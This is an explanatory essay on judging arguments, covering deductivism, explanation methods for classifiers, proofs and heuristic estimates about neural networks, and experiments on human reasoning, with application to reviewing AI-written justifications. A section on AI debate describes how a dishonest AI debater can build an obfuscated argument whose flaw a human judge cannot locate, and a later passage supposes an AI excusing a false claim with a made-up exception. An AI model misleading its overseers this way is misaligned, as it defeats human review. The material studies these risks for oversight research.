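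Deductivism also makes it hard to say what is wrong with a bad argument. Govier notes that if every argument is valid once completed, the only possible flaw is a bad premise. There are also indefinitely many ways to complete an argument, so showing that one added premise is false doesn't refute the original. Thomas responds by calling an argument unsound if every reasonable completion needs a false premise, but a critic then has many completions to rule out. When Govier tried to complete two short arguments about the history of science without using the associated conditional, she needed seven or more extra premises, and even those might not have been enough.

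*Logical Dialectics* raises a different problem, using the example of an affidavit (a sworn written statement). A document looks like an affidavit, and documents that look like affidavits usually are, so it is one. To complete the argument, a deductivist adds "this document is among the usual ones". If this were an ordinary premise, the person relying on the document would have to prove it when challenged. But in law and in much of ordinary life, the challenger has to produce evidence against it, such as a handwriting expert who thinks the signature is forged. The added sentence is a presumption, which people accept until someone gives a reason not to. Default support works the same way, so completing the argument hasn't removed the need for a theory of defeaters. If two experts disagree about the signature, someone still has to decide whose testimony defeats whose.

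Godden (2005), in *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy*, concludes that rebuilding an argument as deductive is justified only if the arguer is aiming at that standard, or ought to be. Hitchcock prefers a principle of charity, assessing an argument by whichever standard gives it the best chance of succeeding. Charity suits a reviewer who only wants to know whether the answer is true. A reviewer who also wants to know whether the AI system argues well risks judging an improved argument that is the reviewer's own, a danger Govier describes for human arguers. For example, a programmer who silently adds "and no branch receives the smallest integer" may have found a good argument, but is crediting the system with a check it never mentioned.

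### Defining a deductive argument

If a reviewer could tell from the text that an argument was meant to be deductive, they would know which missing premise to add. Philosophers have tried to define a deductive argument by what the arguer intends, what the arguer claims, or what standard the argument meets. These definitions can classify the same sentence differently, so it helps to try each on something a language model might write: "The documentation describes the result as a distance, so it must be non-negative."

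Samuel Fohr defined a deductive argument as one whose author intends the premises to necessitate the conclusion. If the author intends only to make the conclusion probable, the argument is inductive. This distinction is hard to apply even to human authors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Dom Pérignon is a champagne; so, it is made in France." Someone who thinks champagne comes from the Champagne region by definition may intend this as a proof, while someone who uses the word for any fizzy wine may intend only to show that the conclusion is likely. Often the author has neither intention. In Hitchcock's example, a man tells his wife that she ought to help paint the kitchen because she promised to. He wants her help and has probably never considered whether her promise necessitates the conclusion.

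It isn't clear that a language model's text has an author who could have that intention. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that such models only appear to perform abduction, the kind of inference people make when they see a wet lawn and conclude that it rained. On their account, a model learns which words tend to follow which. Because people's writing is full of explanations, a likely continuation of a question is often an explanation, and the design of chat products encourages users to read it as the result of reasoning. They think the models produce candidate explanations without testing them against the world, unless someone connects the models to other systems that do the testing.

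Other researchers disagree. Floridi and colleagues report the view that models form an implicit picture of the world and can reason within it to some extent, and they cite tests in which models chose the best explanation of a story about as well as people. A system trained to predict words may also carry out inferences in order to predict them well, so the training method alone doesn't show whether models reason. But whoever is right, the definition by intention doesn't help a reviewer. If models have no intentions, nothing they write is a deductive argument, not even a flawless proof, and if they do have intentions, the reviewer can't see them.

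The best-known definition based on claimed support comes from the logician Irving Copi, whose textbooks call an argument deductive if its conclusion "is claimed to follow" from the premises with absolute necessity. This definition can apply to text without an author if the wording expresses that claim. Bowles (1994), in *The Deductive/Inductive Distinction*, imagines pebbles on a beach that have fallen by chance into a sentence meaning that Fido certainly has fleas, because he is a dog and all dogs have them. Nobody is making an argument, but the wording still expresses how strongly the premises are supposed to support the conclusion. The same is true of a model's text, however it was produced.

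Bowles then counts an inference as good if the premises support the conclusion as strongly as the argument claims. "Most papers are too long" makes it probable, but not certain, that this paper is too long. An argument that uses the word "probable" is therefore good and one that uses "certain" is bad, even though the premise and the conclusion are the same. This is useful to check in an AI's justification, because an answer can be right and well supported but still be stated with more confidence than the reasons allow.

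Wording is a poor guide to the kind of support being claimed. People often use "must" when their reasons don't guarantee the conclusion. *The Great Divide*, another chapter by Govier, gives examples like "you must be tired after all that hiking". "Probably" can also appear in an argument whose premises do guarantee the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this valid argument: it has rained every day this month; if it has rained every day this month, then probably it will rain today; therefore, probably it will rain today. Govier adds that most people never consider whether their reasons necessitate or merely support their conclusions, and that English has few words for marking the difference. A model trained on what people write has learned "must" from all of these uses. A user can also ask it to sound more confident, which may change its wording without changing its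 reasons.

Under the definition by standard, which Govier traces to Brian Skyrms and Hitchcock, "deductive" and "inductive" describe two ways of assessing an argument, not two types of argument. Skyrms objected to the definition by intention that "arguments do not intend anything", though people who advance them do. *On ‘Deduction’ and the Inductive/Deductive Distinction* reduces the matter to two questions: is the argument valid, and if it isn't, how much do the premises support the conclusion? Neither answer depends on what the author intended. For the sentence about the distance, the reviewer can answer that the stated premise gives the conclusion default support but does not guarantee it, whatever "must" was supposed to mean.

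Govier doubts that all arguments short of deductive validity should be judged by one standard. A promise to help someone paint is a reason to help, but it would be odd to say that the promise makes it 80% probable that one should. Hitchcock answers that we can't assign a probability to most scientific hypotheses either, and that further reasons can strengthen or weaken conclusions about what to do as well as scientific ones. Default support removes some of the difficulty, since someone who has promised to help should do so unless an exception comes to light.

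Missing premises are a more serious problem for the definition by standard. Suppose someone argues, "Fido is a dog, which proves that he has fleas." Bowles observes that we can't tell whether the premises guarantee the conclusion until we know whether the unstated premise is "all dogs have fleas" or "most dogs have fleas". But we would choose between these partly by deciding whether the argument is deductive, which is circular. A reviewer can avoid this circularity by assessing only what is written, or by asking the system to state the rule it relies on. That rule may not be what produced the answer, but the reviewer can check it.

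The definition by standard is the most useful of the three for deciding whether to accept an answer. The claim also matters, because a reader who trusts the word "must" may stop checking.

### "Refused because income is low and two payments were late"

The unstated rule is especially important when an AI system explains a decision about a person. Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to accept or refuse loan applications. It refuses one, and the explanation is "Refused because income is low and two payments were late." Hitchcock's *Inference Claims* (2017) holds that a conclusion follows from premises when an acceptable general rule covers the step, either definitively or with some qualification. Here the rule might be that the classifier refuses every applicant with a low income and two late payments, or that it refuses 970 of every 1,000 such applicants.

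Let x be the applicant, f(x) the classifier's decision and A the condition "low income and two late payments". A logic-based explanation requires that

for every possible applicant z, if A is true of z, then f(z) = f(x).

Researchers in this field look for a minimal such A, meaning that dropping any part of it would break the guarantee. They use automated reasoning programs, which either prove that no counterexample exists or produce one.

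Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Anchors* (2018), requires only that

P(f(z) = f(x) | A is true of z) ≥ τ,

where z is drawn at random from a chosen distribution of applicants and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. The probability on the left is the rule's precision. A precision of 970 in 1,000, or 0.97, passes. The method estimates precision by sampling, so even the claim that the precision reaches τ comes with a small chance of error.

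Both formulas describe what the classifier does, not whether the bank ought to refuse the loan, but they lead to different conclusions about the next applicant. If the explanation means "every", having a guarantor (someone who promises to repay the loan if the applicant doesn't) makes no difference. Suppose instead that it means "970 of 1,000", and that all 30 accepted applicants had a guarantor and none of the 970 refused ones did. Then the next applicant with a guarantor might have an excellent chance, and nobody could tell this from the sentence on the refusal letter.

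In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri, Meel and colleagues checked the precision Anchors reported. They translated the classifier and the explanation into a logical formula and used a program to estimate how many inputs satisfied it. This gave the share of inputs matching the explanation that received the same decision. For some predictions, this share was well below the reported precision. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied the stricter test, checking explanations against every possible input. On most of their datasets, the great majority of explanations from popular methods, including Anchors, failed.

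These results show that a precision figure means little to someone who doesn't know which applicants it covers. They don't show that Anchors fails by its own definition, which doesn't require it to cover every input and makes its precision depend on the distribution it samples from. The set of possible inputs can include applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and a bank may not care how the classifier treats them.

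Later researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by proving that a rule's precision exceeds a threshold, but this is hard in general. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald, Hauch and colleagues, 2021) showed that even finding an approximately smallest set of features that settles a decision with high probability is computationally intractable in the worst case.

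### Proofs and estimates about neural networks

A claim about a percentage can be proved. "This network is right on at least 90% of inputs" may rest on a proof or on an estimate, and the wording doesn't show which.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues worked on proofs of this kind for small networks they trained to pick the largest number in a list. The most obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every list and count the correct answers. With four numbers, each between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. That is manageable, but the count grows so fast with longer inputs that the approach is infeasible for a large language model. A compact proof takes much less computation because it uses an understanding of how the network works to deal with many inputs at once, but it usually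 proves a lower accuracy than the network really has.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small leftovers in a network's numbers that fit no pattern anyone can describe. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of these errors, so if 100 of them could each be as large as 0.01 in either direction, it must allow for a total of 1. The total would typically be only about 0.1 if their signs were independent and random, but a proof can't assume this.

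*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians use such arguments to estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13. Near one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If n being prime were independent of n + 2 being prime, both would be prime for about 1 in 191 values of n.

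But a prime of that size is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime to 1 in 95. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate to about 1 in 127, because when n is prime, n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of the usual third. Accounting for 5, 7 and all the other primes lowers it to about 1 in 145. Each estimate was reasonable given the facts considered up to that point, but none of them proves that there are infinitely many twin primes, which is still an open question.

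Christiano, Neyman and Xu would like a general procedure that takes such considerations and returns a revised estimate. Applied to a neural network, it would assume that the structureless errors mostly cancel, and would revise the estimate if someone showed that they line up. The estimate therefore has default support, which the discovery of a connection would defeat. Unlike a proof, such an argument can stay short when a network is too messy to prove anything useful about. But a reviewer can never be sure that no important connection is missing, and an AI system that presents the argument may have left one out.

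Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) provides some evidence on how well methods like these work. It compares ways of estimating how often small language models produce outputs too rare to appear in ordinary random samples. Extrapolating from the distribution of a model's internal values did better than plain sampling. Searching for inputs that cause the output, and correcting for the search, did better still. So a method based on finding actual examples beat one based on a presumption about the model's internal values, at least on these models.

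### Flaws that nobody can find

In all these examples, a reviewer with enough time could find where an argument falls short. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a harder case, obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw nobody can locate, even when an expert knows the conclusion is false. They found the problem while studying debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The hope was that an honest debater could always point to the bad step in a dishonest argument.

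Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two huge primes. The debater splits the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that nothing in it divides the number. The argument is valid because the conclusion would follow if all 1,000 claims were true, but exactly one is false. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without revealing what divides it, so the honest debater knows there is a false claim but can't tell which one it is. If the honest debater challenges a claim at random, it will almost certainly pick a true one and appear to lose.

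Here the judge could run the fast test. Most questions have no such test, so the judge has to choose between a debater with a detailed argument and one who insists it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge can't always believe the objector, because a dishonest objector could make the same complaint about a long argument that is sound. Checking the steps one by one doesn't help much either, since nearly all of them are true.

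Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a different form of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to name a false one. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a human can judge.

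In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. Small doubts add up, as the arithmetic of chained steps showed, so these probabilities are compatible with the number not being prime. To prove the estimator wrong, the prover would have to find a range where 99.9% is clearly mistaken, which means finding the divisor. The dishonest debater now faces the same impossible search as the honest one.

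Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win under this protocol with about as much computing power as its opponent. Their proof assumes that the true answer has a stable supporting argument, meaning one whose verdict doesn't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. The argument from 1,000 ranges is unstable, because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% leaves the conclusion in doubt. An honest prover therefore couldn't rely on it even for a number that really is prime. The prover could use a different argument, since every prime has a fairly short proof that a computer can check quickly. But nobody has shown that the questions people most want to put to AI systems have stable arguments, and a long chain of reasoning in which every step is essential may be unstable.

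## Reasoning experiments: does it have to follow, or is it only plausible?

Even experts can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, but most bad arguments have flaws that a careful reader could find. Psychologists have tested whether people find them, usually with arguments of two or three lines known to be valid or invalid. Some experiments also test whether people distinguish a conclusion that must be true from one that is only plausible.

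### The same arguments, two questions

Rips (2001), in *Two Kinds of Reasoning*, had people judge the same arguments for either deductive correctness or inductive strength. He wanted to test whether people can evaluate an argument in two different ways, or whether they place every argument on a single scale of strength, such as the probability of the conclusion given the premises, and call it correct if it reaches the top. Heit, in *What Is Induction and Why Study It?*, calls the single-scale theory the criterion-shift account, because switching from "is it plausible?" to "does it have to be true?" only raises the threshold an argument must pass.

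If there is only one scale, then whichever argument is stronger should win more acceptances under both questions. Rips compared arguments like these:

- Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean, so Jill rolls in the mud.
- Jill rolls in the mud, so Jill rolls in the mud and gets dirty.

The argument about getting clean is valid, because "A and B" can't be true unless A is. The argument about getting dirty is invalid, since Jill might be wearing a wetsuit, but it fits what people know about mud. People who judged correctness accepted arguments like the "clean" one more often than arguments like the "dirty" one, and people who judged strength did the reverse. Rips concluded that people have distinct ways of evaluating arguments.

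The preference for the "dirty" argument is odd if strength means conditional probability. Given that Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean, the probability that she rolls in the mud is 1, the highest possible. People who judged strength must have been responding to something else, perhaps how strange the premise was.

Heit and Rotello (2005) point out in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?* that both groups could have used the same scale with different information. The people judging strength may have used more background knowledge, in effect adding the premise that rolling in the mud tends to make people dirty. To rule this out, Heit and Rotello ran an experiment with arguments that had almost no meaning.

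Eighty undergraduates each judged eight arguments. Four were valid, such as "Jill does D and Jill does R, so Jill does D", and four were invalid, such as "Robert does not do V, so Robert does S". Half had to say whether the premises, if true, made the conclusion necessarily true, and the other half whether the premises made it plausible. Everyone also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7.

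Another experiment, with 96 participants, used arguments about categories. "All birds have property C, so all robins have property C" is valid for anyone who knows that robins are birds. "All robins have property E, so all birds have property E" is invalid but fairly plausible. Other arguments replaced robins with penguins, or were about mammals or fruit. Heit and Rotello also included a few weak arguments, such as one from bees to elephants, but left them out of the results.

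| Arguments | Question | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Mean d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Necessarily true? | 89% | 22% | 1.68 |
| Letters | Plausible? | 93% | 55% | 0.93 |
| Categories | Necessarily true? | 92% | 24% | 1.69 |
| Categories | Plausible? | 88% | 57% | 0.78 |

Here, d′ measures how well a participant tells valid arguments from invalid ones. Heit and Rotello calculated it for each participant and then averaged the results, so their figures differ from those you would get from the group percentages.

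Changing only the threshold should leave d′ the same, because the valid and invalid arguments stay the same distance apart on the scale. Suppose the people who answered "necessarily true?" about the letter arguments had relaxed their threshold until they accepted 93% of the valid ones instead of 89%. If impressions of strength follow normal curves of equal width, they would then have accepted about 30% of the invalid ones. The people who answered "plausible?" accepted 55%. With the category arguments, acceptance of invalid arguments rose from 24% to 57%, while acceptance of valid ones fell by four percentage points. A lower threshold can't cause a drop, although one this small may be due to chance.

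The confidence ratings allow a further test. Researchers can treat each level of confidence as a separate threshold and plot the share of valid arguments that pass it against the share of invalid ones. The points for the two groups of participants lay on different curves, and the curve for "necessarily true?" showed better separation between valid and invalid arguments. If the groups had differed only in their thresholds, all the points would have lain on one curve.

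Participants who were asked "plausible?" were not asked about validity, so their lower d′ doesn't mean they reasoned badly. It is reasonable to call the argument from robins to all birds plausible, though it is harder to see what makes "Robert does S" plausible. For a reviewer, it matters more that people who had read a definition of validity still accepted over a fifth of the invalid arguments. Heit and Rotello note that Rips found a similar figure, 20%.

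When asked whether a conclusion necessarily followed, people also accepted slightly more of the valid arguments about typical examples, such as robins (94%), than of those about atypical ones, such as penguins (89%). The two kinds of argument are equally strong, because if all birds have a property, robins and penguins must both have it.

### One process or two?

These results started a long dispute about whether the same account explains judgments of necessity and judgments of plausibility. The competing views are called one-process and two-process accounts, but Heit points out that these names are misleading, because any reasoning involves many processes.

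In a common two-process account, people reason with a fast process based on associations and a slower one based on deliberation, and they rely more on deliberation when judging whether a conclusion must follow than when judging whether it is plausible. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* (Hayes, Heit and Rotello, 2014) describes several findings that fit this account. Similarity between the things named in the premises and the conclusion affected judgments of plausibility more than judgments of necessity, while validity had a larger effect on judgments of necessity. When people had to judge necessity quickly, they became less sensitive to validity and more sensitive to similarity, so their answers looked more like judgments of plausibility.

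Brain scans also seem to support two processes. Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, reviewed four studies that compared brain activity during the two kinds of judgment. Three of them used the same arguments for both kinds. All four found somewhat different patterns of activity, which Heit considers a good case for two processes. But he warns that activity can differ between tasks just because people say yes more often in one. In his own experiments with Rotello, people said yes more often when the question was about plausibility.

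Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They turned both theories into a large set of mathematical models and tested them on three collections of data, including a database of earlier studies. Their method uses only whether acceptance goes up or down between conditions, so it doesn't depend on normal curves. They rejected almost every model they could test, including every model with two dimensions. The one that fitted all three collections had a single scale of strength, with separate thresholds for necessity and plausibility.

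It may seem that the different d′ values had already ruled this out, but they did so only on the assumption of normal curves. Suppose arguments strike people as certain, plausible or weak, in these proportions:

| Impression | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 89% | 22% |
| Plausible | 4% | 33% |
| Weak | 7% | 45% |

A single-scale theory can explain the acceptance rates for the letter arguments by a change in threshold alone. Someone who accepts only what seems certain will accept 89% of the valid arguments and 22% of the invalid ones, while someone who also accepts what seems plausible will accept 93% and 55%. The confidence ratings are harder to explain this way, because they should still lie on one curve if only the threshold has changed. The theory can account for them only with a further assumption, for example that people apply their threshold for "plausible"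 less consistently than their threshold for "necessary".

Brett Hayes, who wrote the 2014 review with Heit and Rotello, also helped propose the single-scale model. *The dimensionality of reasoning* (Hayes, Stephens and colleagues, 2018) explains three further experiments with a single process. In *A test of two processes* (Stephens, Dunn and colleagues, 2020), training in logic made people better at separating valid from invalid arguments. A two-process theory would predict this, but a one-dimensional model also fitted the results. Stephens, Dunn and colleagues argue that researchers dismissed single-process theories too soon.

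Nobody has settled how people reason from premises to a conclusion, and the question may stay open for a long time. Khemlani, in *Reasoning*, counts 12 theories of how people solve the 64 classical syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises, with each statement being about "all", "some" or "no" things of a kind. None of the theories is complete, and no experiment has persuaded any theory's supporters to abandon it.

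Whether people judge arguments on a single scale or with two processes matters for reviewing. If they use a single scale and say that a conclusion "has to" be true whenever an argument passes a high threshold, enough successful tests will look like a proof to them. If they use two processes, they could at least notice the difference between strong evidence and proof. Either way, the same people may accept far more invalid arguments when asked whether the conclusion is plausible than when asked whether it must be true, so whoever writes the instructions for reviewers should choose the question carefully.

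### Believable conclusions

Belief bias is the tendency to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and to reject valid arguments with unbelievable ones. The psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard published the classic demonstration in 1983. Hayes and colleagues illustrate it with two syllogisms:

- No addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes.
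- No cigarettes are inexpensive, and some addictive things are inexpensive, so some cigarettes are not addictive.

The syllogisms have the same structure, and both are invalid. Suppose the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and cheap cigarettes existed but were not addictive. Both premises of the syllogism about addictive things would be true, but its conclusion would be false because every addictive thing would be a cigarette. People often accept this syllogism anyway, because they know that some addictive things aren't cigarettes. They usually reject the other one.

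Subtracting the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones can mislead about how well people tell the two apart. This difference was usually smaller when conclusions were believable, so for decades many researchers thought that people were worse at telling valid from invalid arguments in those cases. But if people accept 69% of valid and 31% of invalid arguments when the conclusions are unbelievable, and 93% and 69% when they are believable, the difference shrinks from 38 points to 24 while d′ stays at about 1. In this example, people tell valid from invalid arguments about equally well in both cases and are only more willing to accept arguments with believable conclusions.

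Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) collected confidence ratings for syllogisms and found mainly this kind of shift. People were no better at detecting validity when the conclusion was unbelievable, as Hayes and colleagues report. Other researchers have found possible exceptions among some individuals. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) list deductive reasoning among several fields where claims about accuracy have often relied on faulty measures.

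If belief bias is mostly a readiness to accept believable conclusions, it should mislead reviewers most when an AI system gives a believable answer with a bad argument. But believing a conclusion doesn't make every argument for it look good. In an example from Heit, "dogs have hearts, so all mammals have hearts" seems much stronger than "lemons have seeds, so all mammals have hearts", although the conclusion is equally certain in both.

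### Exceptions

The psychologist Ruth Byrne showed that mentioning a possible obstacle can stop people from drawing a valid conclusion. In a typical example from her suppression experiments, participants read that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. Most people concluded that she will study late. When Byrne added that the student will study late in the library if it stays open, many people no longer drew the conclusion, although both original premises were still there.

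This is a mistake by the definition of deductive validity, since no added premise can make a valid argument invalid. But few people would read the rule about essays as true without exception. Participants may have taken it to mean that the student normally studies late when she has an essay, and then treated a closed library as an exception, which is how default support should work. The experiments therefore show that people notice exceptions, but not whether they know that a strict rule allows none. Singmann and Klauer note that with everyday content it is easy to construct valid arguments whose conclusions most people reject as highly improbable, and invalid ones whose conclusions most people accept as highly probable.

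People also differ in how they treat known exceptions. Some use a counterexample strategy, rejecting a conclusion if they can think of a counterexample. Others use a statistical strategy, estimating how likely the conclusion is and accepting it if the estimate is high enough. To find out who uses which, psychologists have asked students about an imaginary planet where a stone called a Trolyte gives off gas if someone heats it. The students learn that, of the last 1,000 times a Trolyte gave off gas, someone had heated it in 910 cases but not in the other 90. Another Trolyte now gives off gas, and the students are asked whether it follows logically that someone heated it. A student using the counterexample strategy says no, whether the exceptions make up a tenth or half of the cases. A student using the statistical strategy says yes more often when exceptions are rare.

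In a related experiment, 107 college students read that if it "thardonnes" (an invented word), the ground becomes sticky, and that the ground is sticky. They had to say whether it follows logically that it has thardonned. It doesn't, since something else could have made the ground sticky, but many students accepted the conclusion. They then learned that it had thardonned on 980 of the 1,000 occasions when the ground was sticky, but not on the other 20. This makes the conclusion about 98% probable, but also shows that there are counterexamples.

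Acceptance fell sharply. Students who used the counterexample strategy rejected the conclusion almost every time, while students who used the statistical strategy still accepted it more often. When a different group of 86 students estimated the probability of the conclusion, the same information made no detectable difference to their estimates. So the students who judged logic were not just judging whether the conclusion was probable enough.

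Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing whether people can tell a guarantee from a strong probability, and most people could. In earlier experiments of this kind, only 20% to 35% of answers still accepted the conclusion as logical after participants learned of the exceptions. But the psychologists had counted the exceptions for them, whereas a programmer who reads that 10,000 random tests gave no negative result has to think of the untested input without help. People also use the statistical strategy more when they have less time, which is a worry if reviewers have a lot to read.

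The order of the questions mattered too. Another 92 students answered both kinds of question. After learning about the exceptions, those who estimated probabilities first accepted an average of 0.96 out of two conclusions as logical, compared with 0.53 for those who judged logic first. Judging logic first had no such effect on the probability estimates. If the same is true of reviewers, they should decide whether an answer follows from its justification before they estimate how likely it is.

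### Explaining a contradiction

When the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false too. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, studied which premise people give up. In one problem, participants were told that people who are worried find it difficult to concentrate, but that a particular person is worried and can concentrate. A participant could reject the general rule or deny that the person is worried, and logic alone doesn't favour either choice.

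Vasileiou and colleagues asked 62 people to explain nine contradictions of this sort. Among the explanations they could classify, 83% changed or rejected a rule and 17% rejected a fact. People often kept most of the rule but described a disabling condition, a circumstance that stops it from applying, which in effect turned a strict rule into a default. They thought of these conditions easily. For example, someone with good coping strategies may be able to concentrate despite being worried.

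Another 60 participants read explanations written by people in the first group and then said which statements they would keep, discard or change. Of the revisions that the researchers could classify, 86% were broad, which usually meant changing a rule. But all the explanations described conditions that stop a rule from holding, so they already implied that the rule was at fault. Participants had also been told that the explanations came from a trustworthy source, and no comparison group was told otherwise. The experiment therefore can't show how much the explanations or the trust contributed to the broad revisions.

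In the last experiment, the researchers replaced each general rule with four statements about particular cases. About two thirds of the revisions went further than necessary. When changing one statement would have removed the contradiction, participants changed an average of 2.1 statements in the simplest problems and 2.9 in more complicated ones.

This may be sensible, because an exception in one case is often a reason to doubt similar cases. But people who easily think of disabling conditions can also use them to defend a bad argument. An AI system might claim that a function never returns a negative number, then blame a negative result on an unusual input. A reviewer who finds that explanation natural may not notice that the original claim was false.

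### Arguments that only look valid

People who seem good at recognising valid arguments may be responding to something simpler. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, compared arguments like these:

- If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured. The tumour disappears. So the cancer is cured.
- If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. So the tumour disappeared.

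Only the argument that starts from the tumour's disappearance is valid. Ghasemi and colleagues call the one that starts from the cure pseudo-valid. Its conclusion matches the wording of the rule but needn't be true, because there could be other ways to cure the cancer. The cure may still be a good reason to expect the tumour has gone. Someone who calls the pseudo-valid argument valid may therefore be mistaking probable or default support for a guarantee.

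For comparison, the researchers also used arguments whose conclusions reversed what the wording suggested. For example, the premises might be that the tumour disappears and that if it does, the cancer progresses, while the conclusion is that the cancer is cured. In their first experiment, 202 students judged the logic of some arguments and the believability of others, before and after a short lesson in logic. Before the lesson, they accepted pseudo-valid arguments as often as valid ones. They easily rejected reversed conclusions. A test with only valid and reversed arguments would have made them seem good at logic.

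The lesson used diagrams to show why some argument forms are valid and others aren't. It helped a little, but in a short test right afterwards, students correctly judged only 54% of arguments like the one from the cure, when guessing would have given 50%. In a second experiment, with 130 students, the lesson covered fewer forms, and anyone who scored below 90% had to repeat it, up to three times in all. Three quarters of the students reached 90%.

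This training worked much better. Before it, students' acceptance rate for pseudo-valid arguments was an estimated 93 percentage points higher than for similar arguments with reversed conclusions. Afterwards, the difference was 21 points. The corresponding difference for valid arguments stayed above 95 points, so the students had learned to tell valid arguments from pseudo-valid ones and hadn't just become more suspicious. This was shown only for the argument forms in the lesson and within the same 50-minute session. Ghasemi and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement lasted or carried over to ordinary prose.

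Training did much less when the students judged believability. They were told to compare the conclusion with their general knowledge, so the premises shouldn't have mattered. But they were much more likely to call a conclusion believable when it matched the wording of the premises, by an estimated 65 points in the second experiment. Training didn't reliably change this effect for pseudo-valid arguments, even though the students had just learned why such arguments are invalid.

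Ghasemi and colleagues also tested whether a single underlying variable could explain both the logic judgments and the believability judgments, and found that it couldn't. This doesn't settle the dispute over whether reasoning involves one process or two, because the believability judgments were about whether a conclusion fits general knowledge, while the single-scale theory is about how plausible the premises make it.

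The effect of matching words gives reviewers a reason to ask explicitly whether the answer follows. An AI system can easily repeat the terms of its premises in its conclusion. For example, "The result is a distance, and distances are not negative, so the result is not negative" is valid. "The result is not negative, and distances are not negative, so the result is a distance" repeats its terms in the same way but is invalid.

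### From Jill to an AI system

Reviewing an AI's justification differs from these tasks in ways that could make it easier or harder. Participants usually had to assume the premises were true, while a reviewer has to decide whether to believe them. Participants also judged one short step at a time, often with invented words or letters. A reviewer may know a lot about the subject, which helps them find counterexamples but can also lead them to fill gaps in the argument without noticing.

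The error rates can't simply be applied to longer arguments. People who judged necessity rejected 11% of the valid letter arguments. If a reviewer made the same mistake independently at each step, they would reject at least one step in about 90% of valid 20-step chains. But real steps are rarely independent, and readers often skim a chain or judge it as a whole, so the true rejection rate could be very different. Measuring it would require experiments with longer arguments.

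Most of the experiments also compared valid arguments with invalid ones and did not separate probable support from default support. The students who learned about 20 exceptions in 1,000 cases showed that many people can tell a high probability from a guarantee. Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether "this normally happens" gives a different kind of support from "this happens 98% of the time".

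Finally, nobody was arguing that Jill does D, so participants had no author to trust or distrust and no record of earlier answers to consider. A reviewer may have seen the same AI system give hundreds of correct answers. That is a good reason to expect the next answer to be correct, but it doesn't make the argument for it any stronger. These experiments can't show whether reviewers distinguish an AI's track record from the strength of its argument.

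## Readers of arguments and proofs: students, mathematicians and AI-written mathematics

The participants who judged Jill's mud and the cancer cure read arguments of two or three lines. An AI system's justification can run to several pages, and its reviewer often has a degree. Higher education might make people better at judging longer arguments, and years of checking proofs should help even more. Evidence on these two possibilities comes from a test of university students and from mathematicians who have been grading AI-written proofs since early 2026.

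### A test of university students

*Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* (Berkle, Schmitt and colleagues, 2023) tested 323 students, 267 training to be teachers and 56 studying business economics. On average, they were in about their sixth semester. Each student read 18 short arguments, six each about teaching, sustainability and economics. For each one, they decided whether it was cogent, meaning that its reasons adequately support its conclusion, and completed the sentence "This is (not) a cogent argument because…".

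The researchers wrote the arguments themselves and put a flaw in four of the six on each subject:

- A formal fallacy has an invalid form. Learners with high confidence in success tend to choose difficult tasks, so learners with low confidence choose easier ones.
- An overgeneralisation draws a broad conclusion from too few cases. Energy students who took a seminar on saving water began to live more sustainably, so a seminar on sustainability in every degree would make students in general more environmentally conscious.
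- A circular argument repeats its premise as its conclusion. Company controllers increasingly act as advisers to management, so they are increasingly taking on a consulting role.
- An irrelevant argument gives reasons that have no bearing on the conclusion. England and Australia teach logic from the first grade, so digital change is making logical thinking more important.

Students earned a point only if their verdict was right and their reason was adequate. The researchers accepted any reason about how well the premises supported the conclusion, even if the student named a flaw other than the one they had planted. They gave no point for reasons such as "it is an important issue" or for personal agreement. The table shows the percentage of students who earned the point.

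| Kind of argument | Teaching | Sustainability | Economics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, short | 50% | 30% | 12% | 31% |
| Good, longer | 42% | 44% | 40% | 42% |
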